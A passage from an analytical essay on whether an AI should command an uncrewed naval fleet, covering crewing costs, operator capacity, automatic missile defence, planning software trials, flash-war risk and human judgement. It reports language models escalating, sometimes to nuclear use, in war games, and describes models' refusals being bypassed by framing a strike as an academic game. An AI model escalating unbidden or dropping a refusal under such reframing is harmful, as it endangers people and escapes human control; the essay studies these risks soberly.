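Suppose that ten medium vessels do replace the destroyer, and compare only the cost of people, at an assumed $120,000 each per year. The destroyer's crew of 340 costs the Navy $40.8 million a year. If ten people, including the commander, are on duty ashore at any time to command the vessels, the Navy needs five such teams to cover nights, leave and training. Those 50 people cost $6 million a year.

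Removing the crew from the ship therefore saves $34.8 million a year. Handing command to an AI saves at most another $6 million, and only if none of the shore staff stay. On these assumptions, about 85% of the saving in pay comes from removing the crew and about 15% from removing the commander and watch staff. The pay rate doesn't affect these percentages, because it cancels out.

The AI's share of the saving depends on the size of the shore staff. Somebody would probably still have to write the AI's intent and rules of engagement and check what it did. If 20 of the 50 people stay, the AI's share falls to about 9%. If the vessels need 150 extra mechanics and engineers ashore, emptying the ship saves less, so the AI's share rises to 26%, though the amount it saves is still $6 million.

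The claim that software can take on more vessels at little extra cost is a good argument for automating control. If each of forty vessels needed its own remote operator around the clock, covering five shifts would require 200 people and cost $24 million a year. Software that steers the vessels and divides up their tasks could remove most of those jobs while an officer kept command. The 50 people in the command centre would then cost $150,000 per vessel, or about 2% of the middle estimate for running each vessel. Replacing them would save little, provided that they can work fast enough to keep up with forty vessels.

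### Costs that the price tag doesn't show

Much of the cost of operating a destroyer comes from support ashore. When the Congressional Budget Office added a destroyer's share of support units and administration, the number of military personnel rose from 340 to 720, and the yearly cost rose from $60 million to $140 million in 2017 dollars. Removing the crew would eliminate some of that support, such as training their replacements. Uncrewed vessels would still need bases, supplies and headquarters, and they would need some things that a destroyer doesn't. For example, *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* (Gilissen, 2026) describes remote operations centres for civilian vessels, whose staff need skills in data, software and systems engineering as well as experience at sea.

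Repairs are a harder problem. Destroyers averaged 37 reports of serious equipment trouble per ship in the 2021 fiscal year, according to GAO, or about one every ten days. Sailors can often fix a pump or work around a broken one. An uncrewed vessel has to carry a spare system, return to port damaged or wait for a repair team, and in contested water it may be lost before the team arrives.

Congress has tried to address this in advance. A December 2025 law says that contracts to build medium or large uncrewed vessels must require their propulsion and electrical systems to run for 720 hours (30 days) without any maintenance. The test can take place on land, using equipment that matches the vessel's. Passing it would be good evidence that a vessel can complete a month's patrol, but weaker evidence that it can withstand salt and storms or hold up over repeated patrols.

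Losses can cost more than repairs. The Navy intends to take greater risks with uncrewed vessels, and at $66 million per vessel, losing 1% of the fleet a year adds an average of $660,000 to each vessel's yearly cost. Losing 10% a year adds $6.6 million, which nearly doubles the middle estimate of running costs. Weapons and sensors that sink with the vessels may add to this. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy plans 47 MUSV drone ships through 2031* lists payloads, losses and maintenance among the costs that Congress will need to track separately. Still, losing a $66 million vessel is much better than losing a destroyer and its crew.

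An AI commander might also reduce the cost of secure communications. Officers ashore need satellite links that an enemy can't easily jam or fake, and video from forty vessels takes a lot of capacity. Software aboard the vessels could send less data, but it would still need to receive orders and report back, so the Navy would have to pay for a secure link anyway. Gassler and Trinque say that crewed ships will keep control of the uncrewed ones in the hardest combat conditions, and that the Navy isn't moving towards a wholly uncrewed fleet. If so, the Navy will have to pay for the new vessels as well as its destroyers.

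The AI commander has its own running cost, mainly for testing. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) recommended that the Pentagon attend to safety and security throughout an AI system's life, from design to operation and monitoring. Every software change could alter how the AI decides, so a careful navy would retest it each time. How much testing a decision to use weapons requires is a question of trust, but the testing could cost as much as the AI saves. If the AI replaces a staff that costs $6 million a year, employing thirty engineers at $200,000 each to test it would use up the entire saving, and trials at sea would cost extra.

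The best reply is that a navy can copy the same software to many fleets. Commanding ten fleets with human staffs of this size would cost $60 million a year, whereas a single testing programme could cover an AI used in all ten. An AI commander could therefore pay for itself if a navy used it widely enough. But the saving depends on every fleet running the same software, so they would also share its faults.

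Upkeep is another reason to doubt the savings. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Defense One that the Navy's plan would expand the fleet by about a third, while upkeep spending seemed to rise only with inflation. He expects future leaders to retire ships or take them out of service to cover the difference.

### When the US Navy cut its crews

The Navy has tried to save money on crews before. In 2001 it began an initiative called optimal manning, which reduced the number of sailors on its surface ships. By 2009 it had cut the enlisted positions it considered necessary on cruisers and destroyers by about 20%, and actual crews by about 16%, according to GAO. *Overworked Navy ships still don't have enough sailors, government watchdog report says* (Navy Times, 2017) reports that the Navy also raised the standard working week from 67 to 70 hours. On paper, this let fewer people do the same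 work.

Spending on personnel fell for most types of ship, but GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that higher maintenance costs offset the saving and that the repair backlog grew. The Navy concluded in 2010 that the initiative had harmed its ships' readiness, and began restoring the crews.

It isn't certain that the smaller crews caused the higher bills. Navy officials also blamed longer deployments, and GAO did not separate the effects. Smaller crews could plausibly raise repair bills, though, because a small leak that nobody has time to fix can become a job for a shipyard. After GAO's report, the Navy studied its sailors' workload again and decided that a destroyer needed 32 more people, an increase of about 10%.

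The Littoral Combat Ship is a closer precedent for uncrewed vessels, because the Navy designed it from the start for a small crew. It is a fast ship for coastal waters, built in two versions. Contractors do most of the routine maintenance that sailors do on a destroyer. In the 2020 fiscal year, the two versions cost $42.0 million and $49.3 million per ship to run, compared with $80.5 million for a destroyer. But maintenance made up $26.8 million and $32.2 million of those totals, more than the Navy spent maintaining each of its much larger destroyers. The Navy retired the first ship of each version in 2021, after less than 14 years of a planned 25 years of service.

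Small crews were only part of the problem. The ships were also complicated and very fast, and one version had a defect in its propulsion gear. A navy could avoid those mistakes with a slow, simple vessel. The maintenance bill is still a reason for caution, because designing the ships for fewer sailors left a lot of work for others to do.

The extra cost of building a ship that needs fewer sailors can also exceed what it saves in running costs. In the 2000s the Congressional Budget Office compared the Arleigh Burke destroyer with the DD(X), a design with far fewer sailors that became the Zumwalt class. It estimated that the DD(X) would cost $22 million to $32 million a year to run, against $34 million for the Arleigh Burke. But the DD(X) was so expensive to build that it would cost at least $2.7 billion over its whole life, against $2.1 billion for the Arleigh Burke.

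### The collisions of 2017

In June 2017 the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. Ten more died in August when the *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore. The Navy had assigned too few people to its ships to operate them safely, and this contributed to both collisions, according to *GAO urges U.S. Navy to improve ship crewing data management*.

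The *Fitzgerald* had for some time gone without essential quartermasters, the sailors who specialise in navigation. Military Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021) reports that sailors borrowed from other ships were steering the *McCain* without training on its controls. They thought they had lost steering, but someone had transferred it to another console by mistake.

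Tiredness made such errors more likely. A Navy study found that sailors were working as much as 20 hours a week more than they should, according to GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017). Both ships were based in Japan, where GAO had found in 2015 that cruisers and destroyers had no dedicated training time in their schedules. Poor seamanship also played a large part, so a full crew might not have prevented either accident. But repairing the two destroyers cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a budget for smaller crews leaves out such costs.

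Supporters of uncrewed fleets can fairly reply that a ship designed for no crew is different from an understaffed one. It has no sailors to lose sleep, and it doesn't need the kitchens, toilets and air conditioning that a crew would have to maintain. Congress took this difference into account in the same law of December 2025, which barred the Navy from contracting for the first vessels of its merged programme until it certified that they would have no human support systems.

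The reply works well against the evidence about fatigue but less well against the evidence about maintenance. Engines on uncrewed vessels still wear out, and maintenance has to wait until the vessel reaches port. A problem like the *McCain*'s could also arise ashore. A navy that replaces most of its command staff with an AI may need the remaining few to take over a fleet they have seldom directed themselves, using controls they barely know. The cost of keeping enough people in practice for that would come out of the $6 million.

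## Whether people can command a large uncrewed fleet fast enough

Officers ashore could command an uncrewed fleet, which would still keep sailors out of danger and save most of the money. Speed is an argument for putting software in command as well as removing the crews. Supporters of this argument say that forty vessels need more decisions than a staff can make, that a fight at sea may last only a minute or two, and that an enemy can jam the radio link or sink the crewed ship that controls the fleet. They conclude that a navy that waits for people to decide would lose to one that lets software decide.

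Each of these problems might have its own remedy. For example, a navy short of operators can hire more, but extra operators won't help against a missile that is a minute away.

### How many vessels one person can handle

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it, including working out what is going on.

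fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a vessel runs alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. During those 9 minutes, the operator can give a minute each to nine other vessels. One operator can therefore handle 10 vessels (a fan-out of 10), and a fleet of 40 needs four operators.

Neglect time and interaction time depend on more than the machine. Olsen and Goodrich point out that operators who don't trust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, but it may also get less done. The more robots people have, the more they must remember about each one, so interaction time tends to rise with fleet size. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, found that pilots needed about 38 seconds to take manual control of a drone and about 51 seconds to replan its route, and estimated from such figures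 that one pilot could handle about ten drones.

In the example above, an operator with ten vessels is busy every minute, which works only if the vessels need help one at a time. If two need it at once, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting time to the calculation for simulated drones, and the predicted capacity fell by up to 67%. Most of the delay arose because operators lost track of the situation. Even when the drones were so automated that operators dealt only with exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36%. Applying these cuts to the example gives the following numbers.

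| Assumption | Vessels per operator | Operators for forty vessels |
|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 10 | 4 |
| Capacity 36% lower | 6 | 7 |
| Capacity 67% lower | 3 | 14 |

Studies disagree on whether fan-out is too optimistic. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common versions of the formula and found that both overestimate how many robots a person can handle, partly because people misjudge how long a robot can manage alone. But in the simulations reported in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out. The order in which the operator attended to the robots made a large difference. A simulated operator presumably doesn't get tired or confused, so I expect real crews' limits to be closer to the more pessimistic finding.

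Keeping even fourteen operators on duty would be possible. With five shifts and the same assumed pay of $120,000, they would cost $8.4 million a year, or about 3% of the middle estimate for running forty vessels. Better steering software would also lengthen the neglect time, so each operator could handle more vessels. The fleet's size, like its cost, is therefore a good reason to automate control but a weak reason to automate command.

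Fan-out is least useful in an attack, when every vessel may need attention in the same minute. If each of the four operators has ten vessels and spends a minute on each, each operator's last vessel waits nine minutes.

### One person and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried putting one person in charge of a large swarm in its OFFSET programme. In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset sent more than 100 drones and ground robots, some of them simulated, to search a mock town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) estimated the commanders' workload from heart rate, breathing, speech and other signs. Workload crossed the overload threshold in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates, and the commanders were able to complete their missions.

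They managed this by picking tactics, such as surveying a building, instead of driving the robots. Software then chose suitable vehicles nearby. Adams compared it to a quarterback calling a play, according to Oregon State University. When the commanders couldn't rely on the software and had to select vehicles one by one, the work became slow and error-prone. At one point network delays left the display at least half a minute out of date, and one commander described giving orders anyway as "flying blind".

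The result is encouraging for human command, but it comes from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. They also had colleagues who changed batteries, watched for accidents and passed on instructions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five human roles on a team in the same programme. The enemies and civilians in the town were printed tags that cameras could easily read, whereas the officers guarding the strait would have to work out whether a boat carried fishermen.

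Sudden changes in swarm size make the job harder. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked for the colour of one that had vanished. People were less accurate when the swarm had just grown by eight drones, while changes of two made little difference. An operator who takes over a colleague's ten vessels in the middle of a fight would face a similar jump. But the experiment tested only watching, which software can mostly do. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to name one swarm size that people can manage.

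### Eighty-three seconds

A ship's radar can't detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. If the antenna is 15 metres above the water and the missile is flying at 5 metres, that happens about 25 km away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 83 seconds.

The crew has less time than that to decide. Suppose the ship's own missiles average 900 metres per second, and the crew wants to hit the attacker 10 km out to leave time for a second try. The attacker reaches that point after 50 seconds and the ship's missile takes 11 seconds, so the crew must fire within 39 seconds. If the missile misses, the crew has about 11 seconds to notice and fire again in time to hit the attacker 5 km out. In January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* used its last-resort automatic gun on a Houthi missile about a mile away,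 which at this speed is about five seconds from impact.

Navies dealt with this problem long before anyone proposed an AI commander. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, links the ship's radar, computers and missile launchers. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes its settings in *Army of None* (2018). Most require a person to act before a missile leaves the ship. In the most automatic setting, Auto-Special, the system fires by itself at anything that matches rules the crew has entered, while people supervise and can intervene.

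The rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, specify features such as a target's speed, height, direction and distance. A rule might cover only objects that fly low and fast towards the ship. Crews prepare and test the rules beforehand, and the captain decides which to activate, within the rules of engagement. The captain can use a narrow rule near a civilian air route and a broader one in open war. A switch can block all firing. The captain remains in command by deciding in advance what kinds of object the software may shoot at.

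An officer ashore could do the same for an uncrewed fleet, by activating defensive rules on every vessel before the link goes down. **Missile defence therefore requires automatic fire, but it doesn't require an AI commander.**

Supporters have a better example in an attack on several ships at once. If twelve missiles approach and the fleet can stop only eight, some ships must be left unprotected, and no officer can choose them well in 39 seconds. But an officer can rank the ships the day before, perhaps with crewed warships and passenger ships first, then tankers, then uncrewed vessels, and the software can apply that ranking during the attack. The ranking may turn out to be wrong, for instance if a tanker has just taken aboard two hundred survivors. An AI with the freedom to depart from the ranking might correct for this, but it might also depart from it for a worse reason.

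Unlike the missile, the unidentified boat is a hard problem because its intent is unclear, not because it is fast. Almost nothing innocent flies at a ship like a missile, but a fishing boat can move like an attacker, and deciding faster doesn't reveal who is aboard. At 40 knots, the boat covers a nautical mile in 90 seconds, about as long as the missile takes to cover 25 km. A navy with forty vessels can give its officers more time by posting some of the vessels five miles out, which would give them seven and a half minutes.

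### Software that writes battle plans

Most military decisions involve more than a single shot, and staffs take minutes or hours to make them. The US Air Force has tested how much software can speed up these decisions in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, developers had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

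In the first DASH sprint, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers worked out how they could respond to simulated targets and emergencies, first unaided and then with new software tools in similar scenarios. In an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the tools. The software produced three times as many valid answers, with an error rate similar to the humans'. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the teams used the tools second.

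The second experiment, that summer, was about choosing weapons for targets. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helps lead the programme, said that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is roughly 400 times as many plans per second. The missile from the earlier example would fly 288 km in 16 minutes and 2.4 km in eight seconds.

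Claude added that not all of the software's plans were viable. One kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. An officer would quickly spot a plan to send tanks on an air mission, but a tired officer might well miss the sensor mistake.

The official account is more favorable. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true, because people under pressure also write plans that don't work.

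Henley also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 300 would need 50 minutes to check them, so checking can take up much of the time saved in writing plans. Officers would not check every solution, but one who looks only at the software's top three has to trust how it ranked the other 297.

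The software did best in the third experiment, in September 2025. Teams from the United States, Canada and Britain had to solve problems such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

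Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the officers unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The officers often forgot or misremembered details from the roughly 20 pages they had to read beforehand. The company behind the best tool had converted all of that material into a form its software could use, but an enemy is unlikely to allow time for that. Writing such plans is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

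A follow-up in May 2026 combined the tools. One captain said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The article gives no error rates, so it is unclear how many of the extra tasks were done well.

In all of these experiments, software proposed plans and people were supposed to choose among them. The results therefore support giving commanders better planning tools. They also weaken the case for an AI commander somewhat, because an officer who receives good options in under a minute no longer needs 19 minutes to produce her own. She still needs time to choose, and the experiments don't show whether software would choose better.

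### When the link goes down

Planning tools ashore can't help a fleet that has lost contact with its officers. The risk of losing contact is the strongest argument for an AI commander, and there is some evidence that machines can keep operating without it. In trials of CODE, another DARPA programme, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including when communications and satellite navigation were unavailable, according to *GURU* (2026).

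But the aircraft still had a human mission commander. People can decide in advance what a fleet may do while it is out of contact, and for how long. An officer might allow the vessels to defend themselves against missiles for six hours and to block suspicious boats without shooting, and require them to withdraw after that. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that something happens that she didn't foresee. Her orders are probably still sensible after ten minutes, but they may be out of date after three days because the war could have ended by then.

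Supporters can reply that an enemy will learn such limits and exploit them. For example, if the fleet never shoots first at boats, the enemy will send explosives by boat. This is a real weakness, but human captains also have rules that an enemy can learn, and an AI commander would be similarly vulnerable if the enemy worked out how it tended to decide.

Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, apply the OODA loop, the American colonel John Boyd's model of fighting as observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They expect machines to speed up every step except deciding, which will still need a person on the loop with judgement and experience. Others expect a "hyperwar" in which both sides react almost instantly and people play almost no part. Simonetti and Tripodi may be right about what a good decision requires, but jamming can cut off the person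 on the loop, so their view works best if a human has made the important decisions before the link fails.

### Flash war

Fast decisions can also be dangerous. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss, with no news to explain it. A large investor had used an automated program to sell about $4 billion in futures contracts. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, and prices collapsed. Prices stopped falling when an automatic safeguard halted trading in the contract for five seconds.

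Scharre argues that military machines could produce a "flash war" in the same way. Suppose two rival fleets patrol the strait, each under an AI commander. One has instructions to stay close to any vessel that follows a tanker. The other has instructions to treat a vessel as an attacker if it comes within 500 metres and ignores a warning for 30 seconds. The second fleet sends a warning on a jammed radio channel, gets no answer, and fires. The first fleet fires back with everything in range, so the two are now fighting because both followed their instructions, without either government having decided to fight.

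War is in some ways worse than the stock market. No authority can make two enemy fleets pause the way the exchange could halt trading for everyone. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the strangest trades afterwards, but a missile strike can't be undone. But armed forces have far fewer machines in contact with one another than a stock market does, and the machines' owners can design them to react slowly.

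There is little direct evidence, since no two AI commanders are known to have faced each other. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. A single game can show that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

Lin-Greenberg found that people escalate less after losing an uncrewed aircraft, but this restraint depends on somebody having time to decide that a lost machine isn't worth a war. If an AI commander had responded within seconds in 2019, it might have carried out the strikes before President Trump could call them off.

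People watching the machines may also be too slow to intervene. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn that when AI agents pass work to one another, there is less time between a failure and its consequences. They conclude that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee oversight.

The obvious safeguard is to limit how far the fleet may respond without a person, such as returning fire only at the vessel that fired and then moving away. This limit would have kept the exchange in the strait to a few vessels, but it would also take away some of the AI's command authority.

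### If a rival delegates first

Supporters can accept all of this and still argue that a navy has no choice. If a rival lets software decide, its fleet will act while the other side's officers are still reading their screens. The Air Force similarly argues that American forces must decide faster than any adversary.

One way to test this is to measure what share of an action's total time is spent deciding. Suppose a human commander takes five minutes to decide and the rival's software takes almost no time.

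| Action | Time it takes after the decision | Delay from five minutes of deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing 60 nautical miles at 20 knots | 3 hours | about 3% |
| Hitting a ship 200 km away with a missile at 300 m/s | about 11 minutes | about 45% |
| Stopping a missile first seen at 25 km | at most 83 seconds | the defence comes too late |

The rival gains almost nothing when the fleets are moving into position. It gains most in missile defence, where automatic fire under rules set by people removes the delay. The argument is strongest for long-range missile exchanges, because a fleet that hits first may leave the other with little to fire back. Wayne Hughes, an American naval tactician, made attacking effectively first a central principle of his book *Fleet Tactics*.

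Small delays also add up. If a battle requires ten decisions in a row, five minutes on each puts the human side 50 minutes behind. Planning software would shorten these delays, and officers can make some of the decisions in advance. In an open war, for example, an admiral can authorise the fleet to attack a particular enemy squadron as soon as it finds the ships. She has then already chosen the target and accepted the risks, and the software determines only when to attack.

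That option is much less attractive in a crisis, when the two sides aren't yet fighting. Firing first would win the advantage Hughes described, but it would also start the war. Simonetti and Tripodi worry that fast systems will tempt leaders into preventive wars for this reason. A crisis is therefore when speed is most valuable to a fleet and when a mistaken shot does the most harm.

A rival's speed helps it only if its decisions are good enough. If its software takes eight seconds to fire infrared missiles into cloud, the rival is worse off than a navy that waited five minutes and still has its missiles. The rival would have a real advantage if its software matched the 97% scored by the best tool in the third experiment, and if that figure held up against an enemy trying to deceive the software, which no published study has tested.

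The rival can make the same argument. If both sides delegate, neither is faster, and both risk a flash war. They would be better off if both kept people in command, but each would be tempted to cheat. Cheating would be hard to detect because inspectors can count ships and missiles but can't tell by looking at an uncrewed vessel whether an officer or a program gives its orders.

A navy that suspects its rival of cheating can protect itself without copying it. It can automate its missile defences, spread its vessels out so that a first strike destroys only a few, and post others far forward to give earlier warning. These measures require money and vessels, and they won't recover all of the lost time in a long-range missile battle, but they make it less dangerous to let a person take five minutes to decide.

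## What human judgement adds in combat

Advance orders and planning software can give an officer several minutes to decide what to do about the fast boat in the strait. Waiting for her makes sense only if she is likely to decide better than software would. Opponents of AI command say she is, because she has judgement. They use the word for several abilities, some of which are much harder to automate than others.

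### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, give "judgement" a narrower meaning. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, a decision needs data about a situation, a prediction that interprets the data, a judgement about which action best fits the decision-maker's goals and values, and the action itself. A prediction here can be about the present, such as a 30% chance that the boat carries explosives. Judgement involves deciding how bad it would be to sink harmless fishermen or to let a tanker burn.

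Machine learning has made prediction much easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes human judgement more valuable, much as cheap printers raise the demand for ink, so armed forces that rely more on AI will also depend more on people.

In the strait, suppose that 25 people on the tanker die if the boat carries explosives and the fleet holds fire, and that six fishermen die if the boat is harmless and the fleet shoots. Two navies use the same software and get the same 30%. One counts every innocent death equally. The other considers killing an innocent person three times as bad as failing to save one. (Neither counts the deaths of actual attackers.)

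| How the navy counts | Expected cost of holding fire | Expected cost of firing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All innocent deaths equally | 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 | Fire |
| Killing an innocent person is three times as bad | 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 | 0.7 × 6 × 3 = 12.6 | Hold fire |

In general, firing does less expected harm than holding fire when the chance of an attack exceeds *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*), where *K* is the harm the navy assigns to killing the people on a harmless boat and *L* is the harm it assigns to letting a real attack succeed. The threshold is about 19% for the navy that counts deaths equally and about 42% for the stricter one.

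Better sensors would shrink the disagreement. At 5% both navies hold fire and at 95% both shoot, so they differ only over boats that the software can't classify confidently. This weakens Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion a little, because very good predictions would leave fewer decisions to judgement, though some would always remain. Even if it were certain that attackers had tied six hostages to the deck, someone would still have to decide whether to shoot.

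An officer can enter the factor of three before the fleet sails, just as she can rank the ships for missile defence. But she can't list in advance everything that will matter. The tanker's crew may already be in the lifeboats, or the fishermen may come from a neutral country that would enter the war if they died. An AI commander would constantly have to decide how much weight to give such things, which is judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, whether or not the system understands anything.

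### Five jobs for judgement

Opponents of AI command identify at least five tasks in combat that they think require human judgement. They argue that machines can't yet do some of these tasks, could never do others, and shouldn't do the rest even if they could. Better software would answer only the first objection.

Telling fighters from civilians is mostly prediction, so opponents can claim at most that software can't yet do it well enough. A navy can test its software on boats whose crews it knows and compare the errors with those of its officers. A few cases would remain hard even with perfect information about who people are and what they are doing. For example, a fisherman who radios the positions of warships to the enemy may or may not count as taking part in the fighting.

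The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2025) write that so far only human reasoning can assess this, and they accept some delay so that people can make the decision. Software can already estimate how many people a missile would kill, but neither software nor officers have an agreed way to weigh dead fishermen against a sunk corvette. The only way to check an answer is to compare it with the opinions of people, who disagree. The objection is therefore stronger as a claim that AI should not make this judgement than as a claim that it cannot. If there is no correct way to weigh the two, a person who can be made to defend the choice should make it.

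*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists interpreting an adversary's intentions among the tasks that require human insight, empathy and creativity. An opponent's intentions usually show in what he does next, so researchers can test whether people or software forecast his actions better. Here too, it is safer to say that machines cannot yet do the task than to say, as the paper seems to, that they never could.

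Mercy means sparing someone the rules allow you to kill, or helping someone you could leave to die. In September 1942 the German submarine U-156 sank the British liner *Laconia* in the Atlantic. Its captain, Werner Hartenstein, then learned that the liner had been carrying Italian prisoners of war, who were Germany's allies. He surfaced, took hundreds of survivors, British as well as Italian, aboard or in tow, and promised by radio not to attack any ship that came to help.

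An uncrewed vessel can rescue survivors without feeling pity if a navy orders it to. It is much harder to write down when the vessel should set its other orders aside. In 1942, an American bomber attacked the German submarine U-156 while it was rescuing survivors of a ship it had sunk, and the German navy then told its captains to stop helping survivors. A human captain might quietly make exceptions to such an order, but software would probably carry it out on every vessel at once.

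Current software can already refuse an unlawful order, at least in words. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, declined to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. When the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models took part. An officer who wanted an unlawful attack could therefore try to avoid a refusal by describing the attack as an exercise.

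People also obey orders they have objected to. In 1944 the chief engineer of another German submarine, U-852, objected to his captain's order to shoot at the survivors of a steamer, but later fired at them himself. A navy may also not want software that can refuse orders, because it might refuse a lawful one during a battle, though the ability to refuse is also useful as a check on rulers.

### Petrov and Flight 655

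The usual example of what human judgement can do is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983. A satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been only about half sure. He reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight on high clouds, not rocket exhaust. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, but his leaders would have had only minutes to react to a warning, at one of the tensest times of the Cold War.

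On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for a fighter. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner climbing along a civilian route and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported an F-14 descending towards the ship. They sent radio warnings and got no answer. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the captain had two missiles fired at it, and all 290 people aboard died.

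The Navy's investigation blamed stress and the crew's tendency to fit what they saw to the attack they expected. The main displays made this mistake easier because they didn't show directly whether an aircraft was climbing. An operator had to compare one altitude reading with the next during a gunfight.

Petrov correctly judged that his system was wrong, but the crew of the *Vincennes* made a mistake even though its system was right. We can't infer from two famous cases which happens more often. People remember Petrov because the danger was so great, but they don't tell stories about the many days when a display corrected a tired sailor. The conditions also differed, because the crew of the *Vincennes* thought they were about to die, while nobody was shooting at Petrov. An officer who commands an uncrewed fleet from shore would be in a position closer to Petrov's.

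The cases do suggest a way to use both kinds of decision-maker. Suppose that an officer and a program assess each boat separately. The officer wrongly calls a harmless boat hostile 10% of the time, and the program does so 5% of the time. If the fleet fires only when both of them call a boat hostile, it shoots at 0.5% of harmless boats, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. **A person can therefore make a fleet safer without having better judgement than the software, as long as she makes different mistakes.**

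This protection also makes the fleet miss more hostile boats. If the officer misses 10% of them and the program misses 5%, the fleet lets through 14.5%, because either one can stop it from firing. Whether the protection is worth that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The officer's mistakes will also be related to the program's if she sees only what it shows her. Petrov could draw on an argument about American strategy that didn't depend on his satellites. An officer ashore needs a similarly independent way to check the program, such as a second sensor from a different maker or time to ask the tanker's captain what he sees.

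### Language models in charge of a crisis

Most of the public evidence about how AI systems choose between fighting and backing down comes from war games played by language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each game, a single model ran eight invented countries. Over 14 simulated days, the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade deals to nuclear strikes. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

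All five models in Rivera and colleagues' war game escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. No humans played the game, so the study can't show whether officials would have escalated less. Rivera and colleagues also caution that the wording of the models' instructions probably affected the results.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used human players, 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. A carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels, which makes this game the closest of those discussed here to the strait scenario. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and killed some of the militia, and planned what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by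 simulating teams of experts.

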